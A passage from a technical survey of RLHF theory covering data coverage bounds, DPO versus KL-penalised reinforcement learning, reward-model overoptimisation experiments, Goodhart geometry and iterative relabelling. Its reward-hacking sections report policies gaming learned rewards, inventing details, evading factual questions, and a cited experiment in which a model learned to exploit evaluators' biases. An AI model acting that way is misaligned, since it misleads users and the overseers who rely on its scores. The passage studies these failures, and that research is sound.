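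$$V\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}})^2\,\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where true rewards lie between 0 and $R$, $V$ limits the range of the rewards that the policies imply, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The coefficient of the policy that runs has disappeared. The policy is therefore guaranteed to do about as well as any policy that the data cover well, and Huang and colleagues regard this as effectively the best that anyone can hope for without new data.

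The factor $e^{2R}$, which is about 22,000 for $R=5$, comes from learning through comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers prefer the better response 99.3% of the time when it leads by five points and 99.8% of the time when it leads by six, so it is hard to infer the size of large gaps from their choices. The result itself also depends on the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that coverage of a single policy can't support a guarantee when preferences can take any form, including circular ones.

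Many results assume that the reference policy also generated the labelled responses, although developers often use comparisons of other models' output. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) drops this assumption for multi-step problems. The data must still include every action that the reference policy might take in the situations the best policy reaches, because the best policy under a KL penalty keeps some probability on each of those actions.

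In problems with many steps, data that cover every policy may not be enough. *A Tutorial* lists a case with such coverage where the learner's class of models also contains every policy's true value function, yet no algorithm can solve all such problems with a reasonable amount of data. Guarantees for problems with many steps therefore need further assumptions about the models or how the data were generated. Treating a whole response as one action avoids this difficulty.

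### Covering features instead of responses

All these conditions treat responses as unrelated, so that a label on one reveals nothing about another. Reward models do generalise, and a theorem can take credit for this if it assumes a form for the reward. The usual assumption is that the reward is linear, $r(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a known list of numerical features and $\theta$ an unknown list of weights. If the learned reward is linear too, so is the error, $e=u^\top\phi$ for some $u$. Write $\Sigma=\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[\phi\phi^\top]$ and let $\bar\phi_\pi$ be the policy's average features. The mean squared training error is then $u^\top\Sigma u$, and Cauchy–Schwarz gives

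$$\big|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|=\big|u^\top\bar\phi_\pi\big|\le\sqrt{\bar\phi_\pi^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\bar\phi_\pi}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[e^2]}.$$

The first factor replaces the coverage coefficient. Jiang and Xie point out that this factor requires the data to cover only one direction, the policy's average features, and that feature coverage can be finite even when the density ratio is infinite.

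An example from Song and colleagues has three responses with features $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$, but the data contain only the first two. With weights 1 and 10, the true rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, which would make the third response the worst and contradict the paper's conclusion.) Comparisons show that the second response beats the first by 4.5 points. Since the features are evenly spaced on a straight line, the third must beat the second by the same amount, so training can correctly favour the third even though no labeller has seen it. If the first two responses are equally common in the data, the third has a feature coefficient of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$, although its density ratio is infinite.

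Song and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. Reinforcement learning and a method without a separate reward model both made the best response more likely, even though it wasn't in the data, while the responses that labellers had preferred became less likely.

The bound assumes linearity, which fails in the dose example of Bastani and colleagues. With the dose as the only feature, the feature coefficient at a dose of 1 is $\sqrt3$, so the bound limits the error there to about 0.095. The actual error is 0.995, and the coverage calculation does not reveal the discrepancy.

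Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, relax feature coverage further. They argue that prompts in practice are too alike for their features to span the whole space, so not all the weights in $\theta$ can be recovered. They assume instead that, for any prompt and response, the part of the features lying outside the directions seen in training shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training prompts. Errors in the weights for those outside directions then do little harm. They prove that regret falls as $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, and simulations with 24 and 32 features match that rate.

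Li and colleagues assume that the learner receives true rewards on its training prompts, so their theorem covers only the step from those prompts to new ones, not errors in a learned reward. The coverage assumption is also strong, because it applies to every prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 has features unlike all the others, a sample of 1,000 prompts misses that kind 90% of the time, and the uncovered part doesn't shrink. The bound's constant contains the inverse of the smallest variance among the covered directions. With features of limited size, that inverse grows at least in proportion to the number of directions covered, although Li and colleagues call the bound dimension-free.

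### Why direct preference optimisation needs more coverage

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the policy that maximises a reward $r$ minus the KL penalty:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

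$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x).$$

Every policy therefore implies a reward. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry loss, where $Z(x)$ cancels, and adjusts the policy until the implied reward predicts the labellers' choices. It never samples from the policy during training.

Many researchers took DPO to be equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, since both start from the same objective. Song and colleagues prove that the two need different coverage. Their counterexample has one prompt and three responses, and the reference policy gives only $y_1$ and $y_2$. The best policy $\pi^*$ therefore never gives $y_3$. Now take a policy with

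$$\pi(y_1)=\pi^*(y_1)\,e^{-\sqrt\varepsilon/\beta},\qquad \pi(y_2)=\pi^*(y_2)\,e^{-\sqrt\varepsilon/\beta},$$

and give the remaining probability to $y_3$. With $Z$ fixed at its value for the best policy, the implied reward is too low by exactly $\sqrt\varepsilon$ on both covered responses, so its mean squared error on the training distribution is $\varepsilon$. For $\beta=0.05$, a root mean squared error of only 0.01 allows the policy to give $y_3$ 18% of the time. The reference policy never gives $y_3$, so the KL divergence is infinite and the penalised value is minus infinity.

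The DPO loss constrains the policy even less than the construction suggests. It depends on $\pi(y_1)/\pi(y_2)$, which equals the best policy's ratio no matter how much probability goes to $y_3$. Song and colleagues add the accuracy requirement to show that DPO can fail even when the implied reward has the right level.

If the data cover every policy, with density ratios of at most $C_{\text{glo}}$, DPO's regret is at most on the order of $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt\varepsilon$. Coverage of all policies is therefore necessary and sufficient for a guarantee.

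Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs less because it samples from the current policy and penalises what that policy does. Suppose that all learned scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The trained policy must score at least as well as the reference policy after the penalty, and the reference policy pays no penalty. The penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ can therefore be no larger than the gain in learned reward, which is at most $2R'$. This gives

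$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{run}}\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

The data then have to cover only the policies in the KL ball of that radius. If these policies' density ratios are at most $C_{\text{ball}}$, the regret is at most on the order of $C_{\text{ball}}\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the reward model's mean squared training error.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on scores is essential, because reinforcement learning also fails on this counterexample if the learned score of $y_3$ can grow without limit. They consider the limit realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise scores, whereas DPO's implied reward has no natural limit.

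The minus infinity is less realistic, since language models normally give every text some positive probability. If the reference probability of $y_3$ is $10^{-20}$, DPO can still give $y_3$ a probability of 18%, for a KL penalty of about 0.4 points when $\beta=0.05$. The more serious harm is that nearly a fifth of the answers are ones no labeller has judged. Under reinforcement learning with scores between 0 and 1, the formula for the best policy keeps the probability of $y_3$ below $5\times10^{-12}$.

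The guarantee for reinforcement learning can also be vacuous. With scores between $-1$ and 1 and $\beta=0.05$, the KL ball has a radius of 40, so it includes a policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of $4\times10^{-18}$. Because a bounded KL divergence still allows very large density ratios, Song and colleagues must separately assume that $C_{\text{ball}}$ is reasonably small. They conjecture that covering only the best policy would not be enough for this method.

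The counterexample proves that a bad policy can fit the data, but not that training would produce one. Song and colleagues' experiments suggest that DPO does move towards such policies. In a simulation with 500 unrelated responses, half of them missing from the data, DPO raised the average probability of the missing ones. They also added a KL penalty to DPO, estimated on fresh samples that needed no new labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. The combined method still won less often than standard reinforcement learning, so the missing penalty may not be the only reason that DPO performs worse.

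### Gaps in the data and unknown coefficients

When a policy gives a response that never appears in the data, the density ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. A better proof couldn't fix this without an assumption such as linearity. Two possible true rewards that differ only on that response would produce the same labels, so the data can't distinguish them.

If the data don't cover the best policy, no algorithm can guarantee to come close to it, but improvement within the covered responses remains possible. For example, data that cover $a$ and $b$ thoroughly can show that $b$ is better than $a$, even if an untried $c$ is better than both. Some summaries make stronger claims that don't hold in general. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that without coverage of the best policy, no algorithm can guarantee to beat the policy that collected the data.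 *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly calls improvement impossible without further assumptions.

Developers also can't determine the coverage coefficient from the learned reward, because a score of 1 for action $c$ could be based on a thousand labels or none. To calculate the coefficient, they need the probabilities that the data policy gave to the new policy's responses. They have these if a model they control wrote the labelled responses, but not if people or another company's model did.

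Even developers who have the probabilities can badly misestimate the coefficient. Its square equals the average density ratio over the new policy's responses, so they could estimate it by sampling those responses. Suppose the policy almost always behaves like the data, but once in 1,000 responses gives an answer whose probability in the data is one in a billion. That answer has a ratio of a million and raises the coefficient from about 1 to about 32. A sample of 500 responses has a 61% chance of missing it, and the estimate would then be about 1, which would mean nearly perfect coverage.

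The comparator's coefficient is even harder to determine, since nobody knows which policy is best. The ideal strength for Huang and colleagues' penalty depends on the comparator's coverage. Because they don't know that coverage, their guarantee contains $C(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}})^2$ where the bound above has $C(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}})$, which makes the bound ten times as large when the coefficient is 10.

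Tang and colleagues point out that preference labels don't normally reveal the training error in the bound either, because it measures the distance to the true reward. If developers have enough comparisons and their class of reward models contains the true one, they can be confident that differences between the scores of two typical responses are accurate. If the class doesn't contain the true one, held-out comparisons show how often the reward model predicts labellers' choices, but not how far its scores are from the true rewards.

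## Reward hacking: what happens when a policy is optimised against a learned reward

Coverage coefficients bound the gap between a policy's learned value and its true value, but the bounds are often too loose to predict what will happen in a particular training run. Experiments can measure the gap if the trained policy can be scored by the true reward. Human judgements are expensive, and plotting a smooth curve requires many of them. Most experiments therefore use a large reward model in place of the true reward and train smaller reward models on its labels.

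### A large reward model in place of human judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the experimental design that later work followed, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their true reward, which they call the gold reward, was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each learned reward and recorded the learned and gold scores during optimisation.

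They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the policy's parameters alone. It draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, which puts the resulting policy at a KL divergence of about $\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$ from the start. The other method was ordinary reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty. In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's gold reward set to zero, the curves that fitted best were

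$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (this $\beta$ is not the penalty coefficient). The first curve is a parabola. It peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back at the starting policy's level at twice that distance. The second peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and is back at the starting level at 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the parabola from data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then confirmed it with $n=60{,}000$, so it was a real prediction. The other curve can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

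Larger reward models did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly with their size. For reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fitted every size and only $\beta$ shrank as size increased, so a larger reward model mainly delayed and softened the decline. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Using four times as much data improved results, but making four passes over the same data instead of one did not. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started higher and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

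One of the questions behind these averages was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, the one a small reward model scored highest was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 1,000, it was a description of a tornado, with a learned score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't detect any gap between the gold model's labels and what people want.

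Direct preference optimisation shows the same pattern, although it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted them well.

### Measurements on current models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. Their theory assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. A policy within a KL divergence $K$ of the start can then gain at most

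$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit comes from the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The second holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the labels give no information about any others. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best labelled response. As with the optimizer's curse, the highest of many normal draws rises only slowly with their number. With $p=1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this limit by 38%.

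In their experiments, the peak gold reward did grow about this slowly between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. The fit is also a little puzzling, because the theory doesn't allow for generalisation and neural reward models do generalise. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, but didn't train a policy.

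Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, did train policies, with 1 to 2 billion parameters and a weak KL penalty. They put learned and gold rewards on the same scale and calculated the share of the learned gain that the gold reward doesn't match:

$$1-\frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in learned reward}}.$$

After 600 steps this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the policy and the reward model. In one run it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end. The gold reward in that run peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, which isn't reward hacking in the strict sense of a fall in true reward. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty, and an exploratory run with a weaker penalty showed a larger but still small decline. More data for the reward model also helped. With best-of-64 sampling, the unmatched share fell from 42% to 17% as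 comparisons increased from 5,000 to 80,000.

Average true reward can stay flat while some behaviour gets worse. Wang and colleagues asked their policies about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. The starting policies invented details 83% and 95% of the time, and training against a reward model built on Qwen raised these rates to 97% and 100%. Policies trained against a reward model built on Llama mostly stopped inventing things, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar case in robotics, where one kind of failure became more common during training even as the rate of task success rose, so a curve of average true reward would have shown only improvement.

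Larger models show the decline too. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. A copy of each model graded the work, and a stronger Claude model acted as the expert, whose scores were treated as true. The expert's scores rose at first, then fell within a few hundred steps. Even the best checkpoints achieved only 8% and 39%, respectively, of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models hacked less often, but the lowest rate was still 11.9%, for a 32-billion-parameter model with the better of two reward designs.

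### Policies as points, rewards as directions

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give it a geometric explanation. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps discounted:

$$f_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi),\qquad J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}f_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

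Expected reward is linear in these frequencies, so each policy is a point and each reward is a direction in which value increases. The points fill a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never randomise. An optimiser that always takes the steepest route moves straight in the direction of the learned reward until it hits a face. It can't leave the polytope, so it then follows the face in whatever direction still raises the learned reward.

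With one prompt and three responses, the polytope is a triangle. Suppose the true rewards of $A$, $B$ and $C$ are 1, 0.6 and 0, and the learned rewards are 0.8, 1 and 0. The angle between the two reward directions, measured within the triangle's plane, is 34 degrees, so they largely agree. The initial policy gives each response a third of the time and has a true value of 0.53. Steepest ascent on the learned reward first removes $C$, leaving a policy that gives $A$ 44% of the time and $B$ 56%, with a true value of 0.78. After that, only replacing $A$ with $B$ raises the learned reward, and doing so lowers the true value to 0.6.

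As long as the angle is below 90 degrees, the first stretch through the interior is guaranteed to raise the true reward. Every later turn risks lowering it, and the risk grows because each new stretch makes a wider angle with the learned reward than the last.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the true reward rises and then falls in small simulated environments such as grids, trees and random transition tables. This happened in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. The figure is not an estimate of the rate for language models. The imperfect rewards were blends of the true reward and an unrelated random one, not rewards learned from labels.

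The geometry also yields a stopping rule. Suppose the developers know that the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the learned one. If the next move makes an angle $\varphi$ with the learned reward, some possible true reward falls as soon as $\varphi+\theta$ exceeds 90 degrees. The move's gain in learned reward per unit of distance is proportional to $\cos\varphi$, so the optimiser should stop when

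$$\frac{\hat J(\pi_{i+1})-\hat J(\pi_i)}{\lVert f_{\pi_{i+1}}-f_{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin\theta\,\lVert\hat r_\parallel\rVert,$$

where $\hat r_\parallel$ is the part of the learned reward that lies in the polytope's own plane. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round.) In the triangle the gain per unit is 0.75 in the interior and 0.14 along the edge, and the threshold is 0.42, so the rule stops at the edge with a true value of 0.78.

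In the simulations, the stopping rule prevented every drop in the true reward. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any reward within angle $\theta$ of the learned one could fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. The rule requires $\theta$ to be a bound on the angle between the true and learned rewards. This angle compares the two rewards over the whole polytope, so the bound is an off-policy condition, and if it is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds.

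### Ranking accuracy and the speed of training

Benchmarks usually grade a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs that it puts in the right order. This number says nothing about how far apart the scores are. Take a policy that chooses only between $a$, worth 0.6, and $b$, worth 0.8. A reward model that scores them 0.6 and 0.601 ranks them perfectly. But if the policy has one adjustable parameter per response and follows the exact gradient, the log-odds of $b$ grow at the rate

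$$2\,\pi(a)\,\pi(b)\,\big[\hat r(b)-\hat r(a)\big],$$

so training takes 200 times as long as it would with the true scores.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove more generally that the time until expected reward, true or learned, has risen by a fixed amount is at least of the order of $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$. Here $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the learned reward over the starting policy's own responses, averaged over prompts. Training with a reward model that has perfect ranking accuracy can therefore be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that misranks nearly everything can be fast if it gives a single good response a much higher score than the rest.

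The test used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with a strong public reward model as the true reward. The table gives the main cases, with all scores on a common scale.

| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the starting policy's responses | Accuracy on responses from a public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the starting policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned half from each source | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
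| Learned from the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes over the prompts), training on one of the learned rewards worked better than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the starting policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation for accuracy is partly due to the squeezed model, which Razin and colleagues included on purpose. They also found that reward models with high accuracy on the dataset but low accuracy on the policy's own responses worked poorly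 for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

More training helps when optimisation is slow, but makes things worse when the policy is converging to a bad action that the learned reward overrates. With squeezed scores and no penalty, optimisation is only slow, and the policy eventually gets to $b$. In the experiment, the learned rewards that led early on also levelled off sooner, and with enough training the true reward could fall.

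A KL penalty blurs the distinction. At a penalty coefficient of 0.05, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of $b$ by about 55, but a gap of 0.001 multiplies them by only 1.02. With the smaller gap, the policy converges close to where it started, and further training won't move it. Rescaling the scores would help in this example, but not if the reward model already spread its scores widely over responses that the policy almost never gives.

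None of this contradicts the accuracy conditions in the theorems, which concern values rather than rankings. A model that scores $b$ at 0.601 underestimates it by 0.199, so it fails the off-policy condition. The true reward is harder to explain because it satisfies every accuracy condition, yet optimising it at first gave worse results than optimising a learned reward. In the regret decomposition, this shortfall is part of $\eta$, the amount by which training stops short of the highest learned value, and no accuracy condition limits $\eta$.

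Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that errors on responses the starting policy hardly ever gives have almost no effect for a while, even with exact gradients, so a finite training run can end before they matter. Suppose each response's feature vector has length 1 and the reward model is wrong by 1 point. To keep the policy within 5 percentage points of the one the true reward would have produced, up to time 1 in the theorem's units, the affected responses may have a total probability of at most one in 220,000. Each further unit of time divides that limit by about 22,000. Some errors even speed up training, because a mistakenly low score for a common, mediocre response keeps the policy from settling on it.

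Shang and colleagues also trained four language models against 13 reward models each and adjusted ranking accuracy to ignore errors that are harmless under their theory. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4, so there doesn't yet seem to be a good single measure of a reward model's quality.

### Distribution shift, or a reward that was wrong from the start

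The true reward can fall for several reasons, but random noise in the scores isn't enough on its own. Gao and colleagues show that if the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both the true reward and the noise are normally distributed, a fixed fraction of each gain in learned reward is real on average. The true reward then rises more slowly than the learned one but never falls. The results of Wang and colleagues don't fit this model either, because the share of the learned gain not matched by a gain in true reward grew during training.

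Another possibility is that the policy has moved to responses which the reward model judges badly. Write $\pi_\lambda$ for the policy that maximises the learned reward under a KL penalty with coefficient $1/\lambda$. As the penalty weakens and $\lambda$ grows, the formula for that policy gives, for a single prompt,

$$\frac{dJ}{d\lambda}=\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda}\big(r(y),\hat r(y)\big).$$

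The true reward rises as long as the learned and true rewards are positively correlated on the current policy's responses. In the earlier three-action example with the overrated action $c$, the correlation is positive at first because $c is rare. The true reward climbs from 0.62 to 0.67 while the policy shifts from $a$ to $b$, then drops to 0.52 at a penalty coefficient of 0.05, and goes to zero as the coefficient does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two learned rewards with the same largest error. The true reward rose from 0.31 to 0.67 before falling when the errors were on rare, bad outputs, but fell from the start when the largest error was on an output that was already common.

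A rise followed by a fall isn't enough to show distribution shift, although Gao and colleagues expect that most of the decline in their curves comes from reward models failing outside their training distribution. In the triangle, the starting policy gives $A$ and $B$ a third of the time each, and the reward model has them in the wrong order from the outset. The gain from dropping $C$ hides this mistake until the policy no longer gives $C$.

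Better evidence comes from measuring the reward model on the policy's responses as training proceeds. Ye and Benton did this and found that the correlation between the learned and expert scores fell during training. When they retrained a reward model on fresh expert scores, the correlation on the current policy's responses rose sharply, then fell again over the next few hundred steps. A reward model that was equally wrong on all responses wouldn't show this pattern. The correlation is an imperfect guide, though, because the expert scores sometimes fell while it was still positive. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) offers indirect support, reporting that continually adapting the reward model to the current policy's responses led to faster training and better results on new prompts.

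Other errors existed before the policy changed. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model learned during its own training to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on the starting policies' responses, and the Qwen-based model already scored invented details higher than honest uncertainty, by 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations. Policy shift can't explain that, but prompt shift might, because questions about things that don't exist were rare in the training data. The Llama-based model looks more like a case of policy shift. It neither rewarded nor penalised invented details in the starting Qwen policy's responses, and its preference for evasive answers appeared only after training.

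Whether training makes such an error worse depends on the direction of the error. Both reward models scored answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion about the same as answers that didn't, although the gold reward was much lower for answers that adopted it. Agreeing more often would not have raised the learned reward, and the policies did not come to agree more often during training.

Finally, the labels can be wrong, and collecting new labels from the same people doesn't reveal the errors. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) discusses a 2024 experiment in which a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback learned to exploit human evaluators' biases, so its answers looked better to them than they were.

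## Collecting new labels from the policy being trained

New labels can correct a reward model that misjudges responses nobody has labelled, but they can't correct a mistake that labellers keep making. If developers label the current policy's responses, refit the reward model and train again, they test the reward model on the kinds of responses that optimisation has led the policy to produce. Repeating this also allows a proof to use a weaker accuracy condition, because the bound on regret no longer has to cover the reward model's worst error on any policy that training might have chosen.

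### From one batch to many rounds

The argument comes from robot control. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that knows the cost of every state and action but has to learn the dynamics (how likely each next state is after each action). "Agnostic" means the learner's class of models doesn't have to include an exactly correct one.

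Their baseline, called Batch, collects data once. It samples states and actions from an exploration distribution $\nu$, such as an expert's flights, fits a model of the dynamics, and computes the best policy under that model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's average error under $\nu$, measured as the total absolute difference between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state. The policy's total cost then exceeds that of any comparator by at most

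$$\frac{c_{\mathrm{run}}+c_{\mathrm{comp}}}{2}\,H\,\varepsilon,\qquad H=\frac{\gamma\,C_{\mathrm{rng}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $c_{\mathrm{run}}$ and $c_{\mathrm{comp}}$ are the largest density ratios of the two policies relative to $\nu$, $C_{\mathrm{rng}}$ is the range of costs per step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $H$ is large because a wrong prediction at one step affects all later steps. With $\gamma=0.99$ and costs between 0 and 1, $H$ is 9,900, although the total cost can't exceed 100. An average model error of 0.001 could therefore add 9.9 to the cost even if both density ratios were 1.

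Ross and Bagnell consider $c_{\mathrm{comp}}$ inevitable, because no learner can expect to match a policy that spends its time where data are scarce. They call $c_{\mathrm{run}}$ the major drawback of Batch. It appears only because the data did not come from the learned policy, and a guarantee given in advance must use the largest ratio of any policy in the class. The safest choice of $\nu$ is then often a uniform distribution, which makes the bound grow with the number of states and actions. The bound can't be improved in general, because it holds with equality in some examples.

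Their iterative method extends DAgger, an earlier algorithm for imitation learning, and keeps its name. Each round begins with the best policy for the current model. For every sample, the method flips a coin to decide whether to run this policy and record what happens or to draw a state and action from $\nu$. It adds the results to the data from all earlier rounds, refits the model, and computes the next policy. Averaged over the rounds, the cost exceeds the comparator's by at most

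$$c_{\mathrm{comp}}\,H\,\big(\varepsilon_{\mathrm{best}}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{online}}\big).$$

The first error, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{best}}$, is that of the best single model in the class on the data from all rounds. The second is the average amount by which the successive models did worse than that model. A *no-regret learner* is an online learner for which this average goes to zero, typically in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ over $N$ rounds. ("Regret" here compares models' prediction losses, not policies' rewards.) The factor $c_{\mathrm{run}}$ no longer appears because half of each batch comes from the policy whose cost the model has to predict.

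The method can still fail if no model in the class fits the combined data, but developers would see this in the training error and know they need a better class. With Batch, the model can fit its data well and still produce a bad policy.

Ross and Bagnell compared the methods on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. The helicopter had to hover in strong noise, with and without a delay in the controls, and to fly a "nose-in funnel", circling a point with its nose towards the centre. They tried three exploration distributions: small random deviations from the desired trajectory, an expert controller's flights, and the expert's flights with noise added to the controls. Over 20 repetitions, DAgger did well with all three, but Batch did well with only one in each hovering task. DAgger also learned to hover better than the expert, whose linear model worked better near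 the target than in the states the noise pushed the helicopter into.

An older method that used the expert only in the first round improved at first, then levelled off. After 50 rounds of equal size, the expert's data made up 2% of the dataset, so a model could ignore that 2% and still fit the rest well. Ross and Bagnell keep the expert's share at half to prevent this.

### The same argument for learned rewards

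When the unknown quantity is the reward and each response is a single action, errors don't build up over time, so $H$ drops out. Let $\hat r_i$ be the reward model in round $i$ and $\pi_i$ the policy that maximises it. Labellers then score prompts and responses drawn half from $\nu$ and half from $\pi_i$. Write $a_i$ for the root mean squared error of $\hat r_i$ on the first half and $b_i$ for its error on the second. The regret decomposition and the change of measure give

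$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}})-J(\pi_i)\;\le\;C\,a_i+b_i,$$

where $C$ is the comparator's coverage coefficient with $\nu$ as the training distribution. The policy $\pi_i$ needs no coefficient, because $b_i$ is measured on its own responses.

The root mean squared error on the mixed data is $m_i=\sqrt{(a_i^2+b_i^2)/2}$. By Cauchy–Schwarz, $C a_i+b_i$ is at most $\sqrt{2(C^2+1)}\,m_i$, and this is at most $2C m_i$ because $C$ is never below 1. Averaging over $N$ rounds gives

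$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[J(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}})-J(\pi_i)\big]\;\le\;2C\cdot\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i .$$

So the average regret is at most twice the comparator's coverage coefficient times the average error on the mixed data. If training stops short of the best policy for $\hat r_i$, this bound increases by the average shortfall.

Each $m_i$ measures a reward model's error on labels collected after that model had determined the policy, so fitting old data closely isn't enough to make it small. A no-regret learner keeps the average of the $m_i$ close to what the best single reward model could have achieved over all rounds. If that model has a root mean squared error of 0.01 and $C$ is 3.2, as in the three-action example, the bound on average regret falls towards 0.064. However, the usual no-regret algorithms require a convex loss, and the loss for neural reward models isn't convex.

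In this example, the half of the new labels collected on the policy's own responses corrects the score of an overrated $c$ but can't reveal that $b$ is underrated. The other half is collected on responses from $\nu$. If $\nu$ is the original data policy, which plays $b$ 9.9% of the time, about 5% of all the new labels are for $b$ and correct its score.

The new labels can also be comparisons. If each one compares a response from $\nu$ with a response from $\pi_i$ to the same prompt, and prompts are drawn from the distribution the policy will face in use, then the regret in round $i$ is at most $C$ times the root mean squared error in the predicted reward gap between the two responses. This bound does not have the factor of 2, and the reward's unknown zero point cancels out of the gap.

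### The best policy, the average policy and the last one

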